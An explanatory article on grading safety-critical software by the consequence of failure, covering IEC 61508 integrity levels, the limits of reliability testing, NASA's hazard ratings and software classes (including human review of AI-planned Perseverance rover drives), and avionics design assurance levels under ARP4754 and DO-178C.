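# Grading software by the consequence of its failure: NASA, avionics and automotive safety levels, and their use for learned components

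## How safety standards grade consequence

Safety standards for software are rules for building and checking programs whose failure could injure people or destroy costly equipment. NASA sorts hazards by severity and software into classes, aircraft developers give each function a design assurance level from A to E, and carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels from A to D. In each scheme, engineers first work out how bad a failure could be, and that determines how much care they must put into development and checking. The most general scheme is IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. It has four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

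### From a hazard to a level

Suppose a gas boiler heats the water for a school, and a thermostat turns the burner on and off. Thermostats sometimes stick, so the boiler also has a cut-off, which closes the gas valve when the water gets too hot. A small program runs the cut-off. It reads a temperature sensor and shuts the valve if the reading is above a limit.

The engineers first look for hazards. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, which here is overheated water with the burner still lit. They then rate its severity, meaning how bad the worst credible outcome would be, on a fixed scale such as minor to catastrophic. A sensible analyst would base the rating on the death of a caretaker standing next to the boiler. The boiler might burst in an empty cellar and hurt nobody, but a death is a plausible worse outcome, while the collapse of the whole school is too far-fetched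 to count.

Risk depends on probability as well as severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes a hazard, which is a condition, from a risk, which is a judgement of how probable and how severe the hazard's consequences are. A thermostat that sticks twice a year poses a larger risk than one that sticks twice a century, although the resulting burst would be just as deadly.

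The *IEC61508 Guide* explains that the hazard analysis determines what the safety function must do, such as shut off the gas above a certain temperature, and the risk assessment determines how likely the function must be to do so properly. A SIL grades the second requirement. The later steps in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the safety specification through design and testing to maintenance, must then meet both requirements.

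A level applies to a function, so one machine can have several levels. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes is SIL 4, while train door management is SIL 3. A boiler's temperature display may need no SIL if nobody relies on it for safety.

### The four safety integrity levels

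IEC 61508 has two measures of dependability, because some safety functions run continuously and others can go years without being needed. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, like the cut-off, engineers use the probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour. The table combines the on-demand ranges from a guide by Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, with the hourly ranges that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give for railways.

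| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each safety integrity level (SIL) cuts the permitted rate of dangerous failures by a factor of ten. At SIL 4, a function that operates continuously may fail dangerously, on average, once in roughly 11,000 to 114,000 years of operation.

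Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* derives the level for an on-demand function from how often the demand arises and how often people will tolerate the harmful event. If the thermostat sticks once in ten years and the school will accept a burst boiler once in 20,000 years, the cut-off may fail on one demand in 2,000. That is a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which puts it in SIL 3. If the same boiler were in a remote shed, where a burst would cause only financial loss, the owner might accept one in 500 years. The cut-off could then fail on one demand in 50, and SIL 1 would be enough. The device is the same in both cases, but the required level is lower in the shed because people will tolerate a less serious consequence more often.

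### Random and systematic failure

The school's boiler cut-off can fail in two ways. Its relay may wear out, which is a random failure, a hardware breakdown whose rate engineers can measure and predict. Or the programmer may have entered the limit in Fahrenheit when the sensor reports Celsius. This is a systematic failure, which comes from a mistake in specification, design or code and recurs whenever the same conditions do, so every boiler with that program will overheat in the same way. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists less obvious triggers, including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition and wrong data from an operator.

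Which remedies work depends on this distinction. A second relay helps a great deal against wear, since two relays seldom wear out in the same week, but a second copy of the faulty program does not help because it contains the same wrong limit.

Engineers can run a thousand relays, count the breakdowns and use the rate in a calculation for the whole device. They have no comparable count for software. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software faults are present from the first day and that a program is simply correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Failures still look random from outside, because nobody knows when an input that exposes a fault will arrive. If each input has the same chance *p* of causing a failure, and *K* inputs arrive per hour, the chance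 of at least one failure in *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*). A failure rate for software is therefore meaningful, but *p* is hard to determine.

According to the IEC's explanation, which appears in Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity Being Defined As Probability Of Failure?*, developers can generally show numerically that they have met the failure targets only for random hardware failures. For software, developers have to take a set of required precautions and assessors have to judge their quality, with the table serving as a framework for comparing one level of precaution with another. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* also applies the numerical ranges to random hardware failures.

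That list grows with the level. Singapore Standards eShop's *SS IEC 61508-3:2019* (2019), a national edition with identical text, describes the techniques and measures in Part 3 of IEC 61508, on software, as "graded against the safety integrity level". At SIL 4, for example, the draft standard highly recommended formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program satisfies its specification, according to the lecture slide *Safety Standards’ Recomendations*. Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended in annexes A and B*, which deals with Part 2 of the standard, explains that a developer may leave out a highly recommended technique but must document the reasons.

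### Why testing cannot take the place of process

All this paperwork invites an obvious question. Why not run the program for a long time and see whether it fails?

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a program with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*rT*) equal to 0.05 gives *rT* ≈ 3, so *T* is about 3/*r* hours.

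At the least strict end of SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ per hour, this means 300,000 hours, which a hundred copies running in parallel would complete in about four months. At one failure in a billion hours, it means 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine and 342 years on a thousand.

The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that this target is fairly modest, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

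Butler and Finelli took a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, and calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure. The wait was 1,141,550 years with one copy of the system on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A sound estimate requires more than one observed failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined two popular shortcuts. One is to use reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failures that testers find and fix, then extend it to predict the reliability of the repaired program. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the target and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Faults that cause frequent failures turn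 up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and take a majority vote of the versions' outputs. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the same three versions could fail together with a probability of anything up to about one in a hundred per hour. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every team.

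Their own main argument concerns what an observer should believe about a program after watching it run. An observer who had no prior opinion of the program and has seen it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will fail within the next 1,000. To give even odds that it will run for a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch it do so for a billion hours. Anyone who claims more confidence after a short test must be basing it on something other than the test.

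Testing can still show that some functions meet their targets, though continuous functions at SIL 4 would need more hours of testing than anyone can run. The school's cut-off acts on demand, so its testers can count demands instead of hours. By the same arithmetic, 6,000 simulated overheatings without a failure would support its target of one in 2,000, provided the simulations resemble real overheatings and the test equipment is trustworthy. At one a minute, the tests would take 100 hours. Butler and Finelli accept that their conclusion may not apply to slow systems that testers can exercise quickly, but they exclude such systems because they were writing about real-time control. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that where developers can measure software reliability, only following a standard may make them miss chances to reduce risk.

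### Does careful work make reliable software?

Where testing cannot provide the required confidence, the standards rely on careful development, and this is the part of their approach most open to criticism. Aviation guidance at the time openly set no numerical targets for software errors, because its writers judged that no available method gave trustworthy results, and it prescribed good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this meant requiring a very low probability of failure and then certifying software by a method that cannot show the requirement has been met.

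If a development method has met its reliability goal in all *n* projects so far, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success on the next project is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing the goal. Even this estimate is generous, because few methods have any record of verified successes.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject eighteen years later and found little improvement. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) calls graded good practice reasonable in principle but finds little hard evidence that it works. They complain that nobody collects figures on how often a property that developers have "proved" turns out to be false. Users of IEC 61508 could not even agree on what following the practices for a system's SIL entitles a developer to claim about the finished system.

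Defenders of the standards had meanwhile used the 1993 argument to support their own position. They argued that since nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, it had been right to certify software without such a demonstration. This does not follow, because the impossibility of measuring a rate is no evidence that a particular set of practices achieves it.

Littlewood and Strigini, themselves critics, offer a better reply. They argue that good practice is evidence that a program may have no faults, because it aims to find and remove them. Suppose reviewers are justifiably 99% sure that the cut-off's short program is free of faults. Then the chance that a software fault ever makes the cut-off fail is at most 1%, whether the boiler runs for one year or fifty. This is useful to know, but it is a different claim from "fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000", and the SIL table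 gives no way to convert one into the other. A SIL 3 label on software is therefore best read as a record of the care taken in developing it, not as a measurement of its failure rate.

Engineers can also make safety depend less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance did not allow claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, which pushes designers towards separate protection. On the boiler, this could be a spring-loaded relief valve with no code. If the valve fails once in 100 demands, independently of the program, the cut-off can be allowed to fail once in 20, and its required level drops from SIL 3 to SIL 1.

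### Components that learn from data

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from a model trained on data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. One example would be a model that recognises a dangerous flame in pictures from a camera on the school's burner. Its training data are pictures labelled with the right answer, which a training procedure uses to set the model's internal numbers. Developers hold back other labelled pictures, the test data, to estimate how often the finished model errs. The National Academies observe that the data in effect specify what a learned component should do, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Developers therefore also state an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a model that inspects welds, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues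 report limits on the image's brightness, its rotation (30 degrees either way) and the displacement of the part (up to 5 millimetres). For the burner, the domain might be one type of gas, one type of nozzle and a clean lens. If soot covers the lens, the model is outside its domain, and the error rate from the test pictures no longer applies.

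## NASA's hazard severity and software classes, and the AI-planned drives on Mars

NASA uses several ratings instead of a single scale like the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. Its engineers rate the severity of each hazard, decide whether the software is safety-critical, and assign it a class from A to F. Until 2020 they also rated how much control the software had over the hazard. Because these ratings measure different things, software that could kill a wind-tunnel technician may belong to a lower class than software that could only ruin a space telescope.

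On a lander that carries astronauts to the surface of the Moon, one program controls the descent engine. It opens the valves, sets the thrust and shuts the engine down after touchdown. If the program shut the engine down 200 metres above the surface, the lander would hit the ground about 16 seconds later at roughly 90 kilometres per hour, even if it had been hovering.

### Severity and likelihood

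NASA's severity scale comes from the US military's. MIL-STD-882, the Defense Department's standard for system safety, dates from 1969 and has four categories of harm: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. Its 2012 revision also sets monetary thresholds for them, so a loss of $10 million or more is catastrophic even if nobody is hurt. NASA kept the four categories but usually calls the third one moderate.

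NASA's *Software Safety Standard* (2013) defines a catastrophic hazard as one that could cause death or permanent disability, the loss of a vehicle, major system or ground facility, or severe environmental damage. In the accompanying guidebook, NASA described a critical hazard as one that could cause severe injury or major damage, and a moderate hazard as one that could cause minor injury or damage. The early engine shutdown is catastrophic because the crew would probably die.

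To decide which hazards to deal with first, engineers combine severity with likelihood in a matrix, in which 1 is the highest priority and 7 the lowest. NASA gives this version as a common one:

| Likelihood | Negligible | Moderate | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Probable | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Possible | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Unlikely | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Improbable | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

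If the lander's engineers think an early shutdown is unlikely, that hazard gets a 3. A moderate hazard that they think is likely, such as a hatch that keeps bruising people's hands, gets a 2 and so comes first. The matrix sets the order of work, and a catastrophic hazard with a 3 could still kill the crew.

The Space Shuttle programme used another scale to rate hardware by the effect of its failure. A part was criticality 1 if its failure could lead to loss of the crew or vehicle, 2 if it could lead to loss of the mission, and 3 if the effect was smaller. Categories 1R and 2R covered redundant parts, where the same loss would follow only if all of them failed. A single fuel valve on the lander's engine would be criticality 1, but two valves in parallel would be 1R if either could feed the engine alone.

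The R is justified only if the backup can be relied on. NASA rated the booster joint that failed on the Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as 1R until 1982, when it changed the rating to 1 because engineers no longer trusted the second seal to hold if the first one leaked. The R would be even more misleading for software, because a second computer running the same engine program does not protect against a systematic failure.

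### How much control the software has

A catastrophic hazard may depend entirely on software or hardly at all. MIL-STD-882 therefore acquired a set of software control categories, which NASA adapted. They describe how much authority a program has over the hazard, and whether anything else could prevent the harm in time. In its 2013 standard, NASA combined the control category with severity to get a control risk index, from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk):

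| Control category | What the software does | Negligible or marginal | Moderate | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Controls a safety-critical function on its own; its failure leads directly to the hazard | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| II | Controls the hazard, but other safety systems can partly compensate | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| III | Has several non-software safeguards behind it, or needs a person to complete its commands | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
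| IV | Has no control over hazardous hardware and produces no safety-critical data for an operator | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

NASA added an A to the category for software that controls the hazard and a B for software that supplies safety data. The lander's engine program is in category IA because it acts on its own and nobody on board could reliably diagnose an early shutdown and restart the engine in 16 seconds. Its index is therefore 1. If an astronaut had to confirm every engine command, the program would move to category III and its index would be 2, though the crash would be just as deadly.

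An index of 1 meant that developers had to put more effort into analysing and testing the software, but NASA did not treat it as a reason to reject the design. To decide how much effort was needed, developers considered likelihood again, using a second matrix with the control risk index in place of severity. This gave a score from 1 to 7. Projects that scored 1 or 2 had to meet all the requirements of the standard. Those that scored 5, 6 or 7 mainly had to do the assessment, record it and repeat it when the software changed. For scores of 3 or 4, the requirements were a matter of judgement about the particular project.

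This last step was the weakest. For the lander's engine program, a likelihood of "possible" gives a 2, so every requirement applies, while "improbable" gives a 4, which lets the developers negotiate them. NASA called the estimate "most often an educated guess, especially for software", and Butler and Finelli had shown twenty years earlier why nobody can measure very low failure rates for such programs. So developers who judged a failure improbable could end up with fewer of the checks that might have supported that judgment. NASA did warn them that a low likelihood did not justify dropping precautions against catastrophic or critical hazards.

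### A yes-or-no test

NASA cancelled the 2013 standard, NASA-STD-8719.13, in June 2020 and merged its content into NASA-STD-8739.8. Under Revision B of that document, the *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), software is safety-critical if it meets any one of five criteria. The table applies these criteria to the lander.

| Criterion | The descent-engine program |
|---|---|
| Causes or contributes to a hazardous condition or event | Yes. A wrong shutdown command makes the lander fall. |
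| Provides control or mitigation for a hazardous condition or event | Yes. It adjusts the thrust to keep the descent speed within limits. |
| Controls safety-critical functions | Yes. The engine is what keeps the crew from crashing. |
| Mitigates damage if a hazardous condition or event occurs | Only if it has a further task, such as closing the fuel valves after a hard landing. |
| Detects, reports and takes corrective action if the system reaches a potentially hazardous state | Yes, if it watches the fuel pressure and switches to a backup valve when the pressure drops. |

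Engineers must be able to trace their decision on whether software is safety-critical to a hazard analysis. Likelihood no longer affects that decision, so software that could cause an early shutdown is safety-critical even if its developer thinks the shutdown is improbable.

The 2013 standard had a similar test, but only as a first screening before the control categories. It also classed as safety-critical any software that shared a processor with safety-critical software without proper separation, processed data leading directly to safety decisions, or helped to verify a safety-critical system, including simulators. None of these is a separate criterion in the current list. An engineer can still classify a simulator as safety-critical, but must argue that a false result would contribute to a hazard.

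NASA's current standard also defines "safety-critical" broadly, to cover anything that could lead to severe injury, major damage or mission failure if done wrongly. A robotic spacecraft with nobody near it can therefore carry safety-critical software.

### Software classes

NASA also sorts software into classes, because a yes-or-no test cannot set different amounts of work for a Moon lander and a laboratory rig. *Software Engineering Requirements*, NPR 7150.2D (NASA, 2022), defines the classes. It took effect on 8 March 2022 and expires on 8 March 2027. The examples here come from the class descriptions and the list of projects by class in NASA's software engineering handbook.

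| Class | Kind of software | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Human-rated space systems | Human Landing System, Orion flight software |
| B | Space systems without a crew, and large aeronautics vehicles | Mars 2020 (the Perseverance mission), James Webb Space Telescope |
| C | Mission support, smaller aircraft and major research facilities | Multi-Mission Ground Systems and Services, wind-tunnel controls |
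| D | Basic science, engineering design and research | Models of ice formation, computer-aided design tools |
| E | Design concepts and general-purpose tools | File converters, counters of lines of code |
| F | Business and information technology | Payroll, the NASA web portal |

NASA's software class depends on how the agency uses the software, how important the system is to its major programmes, how much people depend on it, how complex it is and how much the agency has invested. Hazard severity is only loosely related to these factors, which is why a telescope's software is in Class B, while software for a wind tunnel that could injure its operators is in Class C. The class and whether the software is safety-critical together determine the minimum set of requirements. Safety-critical software must be in Class D or higher, and if two classes seem to fit, the higher one applies.

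Lower classes have fewer and less strict requirements. For example, NASA requires two cost models for a Class A or B project worth $2 million or more, but only one for Class C or D. The lander's engine program is Class A because the crew's vehicle cannot operate without it, while an astronaut's own music player on the same lander falls in a lower class.

### Design rules

Most of the requirements concern how people work, but some concern what the finished program must do. NASA's *SWE-134* lists twelve such rules for safety-critical software and for mission-critical software, meaning software that must keep working for the mission to succeed.

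Several of the rules involve a safe state, in which the system's hazards are under control. The software must start, restart and shut down its functions in a known safe state, move safely between its defined states, and be able to put the system into a safe state. For the lander, the safe state changes during the flight. On the way to the Moon, the engine is safe when it is off. At 200 metres above the surface, switching it off is hazardous, and the safe response to a fault might be to climb back to orbit. Software that switches the engine off after every error would follow the wording of the rule but could kill the crew.

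Under another rule, no single software event or action may start an identified hazard. Suppose a sensor in one of the lander's legs signals touchdown when the leg jolts open during the descent. If the program shuts down the engine on that signal alone, one false reading is enough to cause the crash. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 for this reason. A better design would also require a signal from a second leg and a radar height of less than a metre or two.

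The remaining rules mostly stop errors before they reach the engine. NASA requires the program to check its inputs and outputs, check that the conditions for a critical command hold before carrying it out, and reject commands that arrive out of sequence when running them would be dangerous. An operator needs at least two independent actions to override the program. The program must also handle errors, detect accidental changes to its memory, which radiation can cause in space, and respond to a fault before it causes harm. If the engine cuts out at 200 metres, the program must restart it well within 16 seconds, because the lander also needs time to slow down.

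NASA also has software assurance staff, who check the developers' work, confirm that someone has tested any uplinked data and scripts (those sent to the spacecraft from Earth) that affect hazardous behaviour. A correct program can still do harm if it receives bad instructions, and an AI model has recently produced instructions for Mars.

### The drives of December 2025

The Perseverance rover has been exploring Jezero Crater on Mars since 2021. A radio signal can take about twenty minutes to reach it, so nobody can steer it live. Human planners at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover for NASA, study pictures of the terrain and choose waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They send this plan to the rover, which drives between the waypoints and steers around obstacles on the way.

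For two drives in December 2025, JPL gave this planning work to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analysed high-resolution images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

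Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives more detail on the method, though the company has an obvious interest in the story. JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its draft. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language.

Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover. NASA JPL reports that they verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the values a rover transmits about itself, to check that the commands were compatible with its flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route.

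People also changed the plan. JPL's announcement describes a route made without input from human route planners, using the same imagery and data that they use. But according to Anthropic, the engineers who reviewed the route had ground-level pictures that the model had not seen. These showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers split that part of the route into shorter segments. The accounts are compatible if JPL was describing only the first draft, but the difference matters because sand is one of the main dangers, and an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

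Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours, averaging about 100 metres an hour. Together they make up about 1% of the rover's total distance, which NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) puts at more than 45 kilometres by 11 October 2026.

Two successful drives are weak evidence about the model. The formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods gives an expected chance of 3 in 4 that the next drive will succeed after two successes in two attempts. The successes also reflect the whole system, including the simulation, the drivers' corrections and the rover's own obstacle avoidance, so they do not show how the model's unedited routes would have performed.

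### Which class and which checks

No astronauts were near the Perseverance rover, so a bad route could end the mission but not kill anyone. Jalopnik's *Mars Rover Can't Escape AI Even On A Whole Separate Planet* values the rover at $2.7 billion. The severity scale in NASA's 2013 standard rates the loss of a vehicle as catastrophic, the same as the death of a crew. Perseverance and the Moon lander therefore share a severity rating but differ in software class, since NASA puts the lander's software in Class A and the Mars 2020 mission in Class B.

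JPL's announcement gives no class for the planning software, so the classification here is inferred from NASA's definitions. NASA puts ground software in Class B if it is required to operate a rover, which includes commanding it. Mission-planning support can be Class C. Class D also covers some planning tools, but not software that can affect mission objectives, as a planner could by routing the rover into deep sand. For two trial drives, with human planners ready to take over, Class C is defensible because the model was not strictly required. If the rover came to depend on the model for routine driving, Class B would be the natural choice.

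The planner would probably count as safety-critical too, because a bad route contributes to a hazard and NASA's definition includes mission failure. Even if it didn't, it would be mission-critical once the rover depended on it, and the twelve design rules cover both categories. NASA's standards bind JPL only as far as its contract with the agency specifies, so these classifications don't establish what JPL was formally required to do.

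NASA requires projects that use a commercial product to verify and validate it to the same level as similar software developed for the purpose. JPL cannot do this for Claude, a general-purpose model, in the way it would for a conventional route planner. JPL's engineers did not write the model's requirements, and nobody can inspect its weights to confirm that it will recognise every sand ripple.

They can, however, check each plan. A drive plan is a short list of commands that people can read and a simulator can run, and the rover stays where it is until they finish. This fits NASA's rule on testing uplinked scripts, which applies whether a person or a model wrote them. Checking each plan also means they only have to decide whether that drive is safe, which is manageable. They don't have to establish whether the model will ever plan a dangerous route, which they can't do.

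The arrangement also partly meets the rule against single events. One bad waypoint would have to get past the simulation, the human drivers and the rover's obstacle avoidance before it did any harm. The planner would be in category III of the old control categories, since its commands took effect only when a person sent them. With a catastrophic hazard, that gives an index of 2, compared with 1 for the lander's engine program.

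These safeguards are not fully independent, though. A simulation built from the same orbital pictures as the route would miss the same soft sand. In its 2013 standard, NASA told engineers to look for places where a simulator might give false reassurance, and this would be one. The rover's own navigation detects only what is in front of it and cannot plan far ahead. In the published accounts, the improvements to the route came from people with better pictures.

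Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect the model to halve planning time, and Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, looks forward to kilometre-scale drives with less work for operators. A one-kilometre drive planned in ten-metre segments would have a hundred segments to review. Saving time on drafting would leave that review intact, but saving it on the review itself would remove the safeguard whose effect was most visible in December.

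### Putting a model on the spacecraft

JPL's managers also imagine models running on board rovers, helicopters and drones. Nobody on Earth could then check each plan before the vehicle acted on it, so more of the assurance would have to come from the model and the software around it.

NASA's existing rules would still apply. NASA defines software to include the data a program needs to operate, which on a natural reading includes a model's learned parameters. A conventional program could enforce many of the twelve design rules from outside the model. It could reject waypoints on slopes that are too steep, block commands that arrive out of order, and stop the rover if the model produced no output in time.

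Stopping is usually safe for a rover but not for a lander 200 metres above the Moon, where the surrounding program would need another way to land or climb away. The same model could therefore be acceptable in the rover but not in the lander, even if it made mistakes equally often in both.

Other parts of the rules work poorly for learned components. NASA's coding guidance tells developers to avoid recursion, in which a function calls itself, and to review any code with too many branching paths. The code that runs a neural network can easily pass both checks because it is mostly repeated multiplication and addition. The mistakes are in the learned numbers, which neither check covers.

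Testing has a similar gap. NASA's 2013 standard described testing small units of code as often the only chance to check every path against the full range of expected inputs. That is feasible for a temperature reading, but a greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values. Testers can try only a tiny sample and must argue that it represents the pictures the camera will take on Mars.

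In 2024 the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which produces common standards for European space projects, published a machine learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A. ECSS handbooks are advisory, so a project that flies a learned component must still meet the ordinary software standards in its contract.

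## Design assurance levels in avionics and the Boeing 737 MAX

Civil aviation links severity, probability and development effort, whereas NASA uses separate ratings. Engineers work out how each aircraft function could go wrong and sort the resulting failure conditions into five severity categories. The category determines how often a condition may occur. It also determines the design assurance level (DAL), from E to A, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function.

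A mistake in the severity category affects everything based on it. Boeing underestimated how severe a failure of one flight-control function on the 737 MAX would be, and that function contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

### From failure condition to probability

An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing called the stabiliser. On many airliners an electric motor tilts it to trim the aircraft, so the pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

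In a functional hazard assessment, engineers ask what would happen in each phase of flight if the trim stopped working or moved when it should not, and whether the crew would notice. If the motor stops, the pilots can turn a wheel by hand, which is more work. If the motor drives the stabiliser to its nose-down limit and nobody can stop it, the aircraft may dive into the ground.

The categories and limits in the table come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large aircraft. The levels in the last column come from ARP4754, an industry guideline on developing aircraft systems.

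| Category | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
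| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same categories and the same limit for catastrophic conditions, according to Bentley (2024), writing for a training company.

Each limit is a quantitative safety objective, the highest acceptable average probability of a failure condition per flight hour. To calculate the average, engineers divide the chance that the condition arises on a typical flight by the length of the flight in hours. A chance of four in a billion on a four-hour flight comes to 10⁻⁹ per hour. The limits are orders of magnitude, so the FAA may accept a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition. It requires no calculation for minor conditions.

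The figure of one in a billion came from accident records. According to *AMJ25.1309*, the older European guidance, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and roughly a tenth of these were due to aircraft systems. New designs should do no worse, which gave all the systems together a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Nobody could check a design against this combined limit until they had analysed every system on the aircraft, so the regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The hundred was a convenient round number, so the 10⁻⁹ limit is approximate.

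The FAA requires that catastrophic conditions have a low probability and that no single failure can cause one, however unlikely that failure is. Suppose a controller runs the trim motor and a separate monitor cuts the power if the motor runs for too long. An unchecked runaway then takes two failures, but the monitor might break without anyone noticing. If it breaks once in 100,000 hours and mechanics test it every 100 hours, the chance that it is already broken when needed is at most about 1 in 1,000. To keep the probability of an unchecked runaway within 10⁻⁹ per hour, the controller may then run the motor too long at most once in a million hours (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹).

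### Levels for functions and their parts

This arithmetic covers random failures but not systematic ones, which result from what the FAA calls errors. Engineers can find the errors in a simple device by testing it exhaustively. The FAA considers exhaustive testing impossible or impractical for complex systems, so it accepts development assurance instead, which is planned work to find and correct errors.

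SAE International, an engineering society, publishes ARP4754 for this purpose. A companion document, ARP4761, covers analysis methods such as fault trees, which trace a failure condition back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

Under ARP4754, engineers assign each function a level based on its most severe failure condition. They then assign a level to each item, meaning a piece of software or hardware that carries out part of the function. An uncontrollable trim runaway is catastrophic, so the trim function is level A. If one program could cause the runaway on its own, that program is also level A.

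With the monitor in place, a runaway would require an error in both the controller and the monitor. ARP4754 therefore allows developers to develop one of the two to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. The usual choice would be a simple monitor at level A and a complicated controller at level C, since the most rigorous work takes the least effort on the smallest program. The controller must go above level C if it could cause some other severe condition on its own.

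The reduction is valid only if the two parts are independent, with different requirements and separately developed designs. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate development does not guarantee independence. A monitor is more likely to be independent than a second version, because it solves a different and much easier problem. But if it shares a sensor with the controller, one false reading can cause both to fail.

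### What a level costs under DO-178C

For software, the level determines which parts of DO-178C apply. RTCA, a US standards organisation, publishes DO-178C jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It consists mainly of objectives, which are results the developer must show evidence for. One objective is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements.

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Structural coverage |
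|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision, and modified condition/decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

The largest step is from level D to level C. At level D, developers test the program against its high-level requirements, but nobody has to review the source code. At level C, they must also write detailed requirements, then review and test the code against them. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but many more of its objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must check the work.

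Developers must also maintain traceability, which means documented links in both directions between each requirement and the design, code and tests that implement and check it. For example, if one requirement is that the trim may move nose-down automatically only when the flaps (wing panels extended for take-off and landing) are up, a reviewer should be able to follow it to the line of code that checks the flaps and to the test that exercises that line. Developers must justify or remove any line of code that can't be traced back to a requirement.

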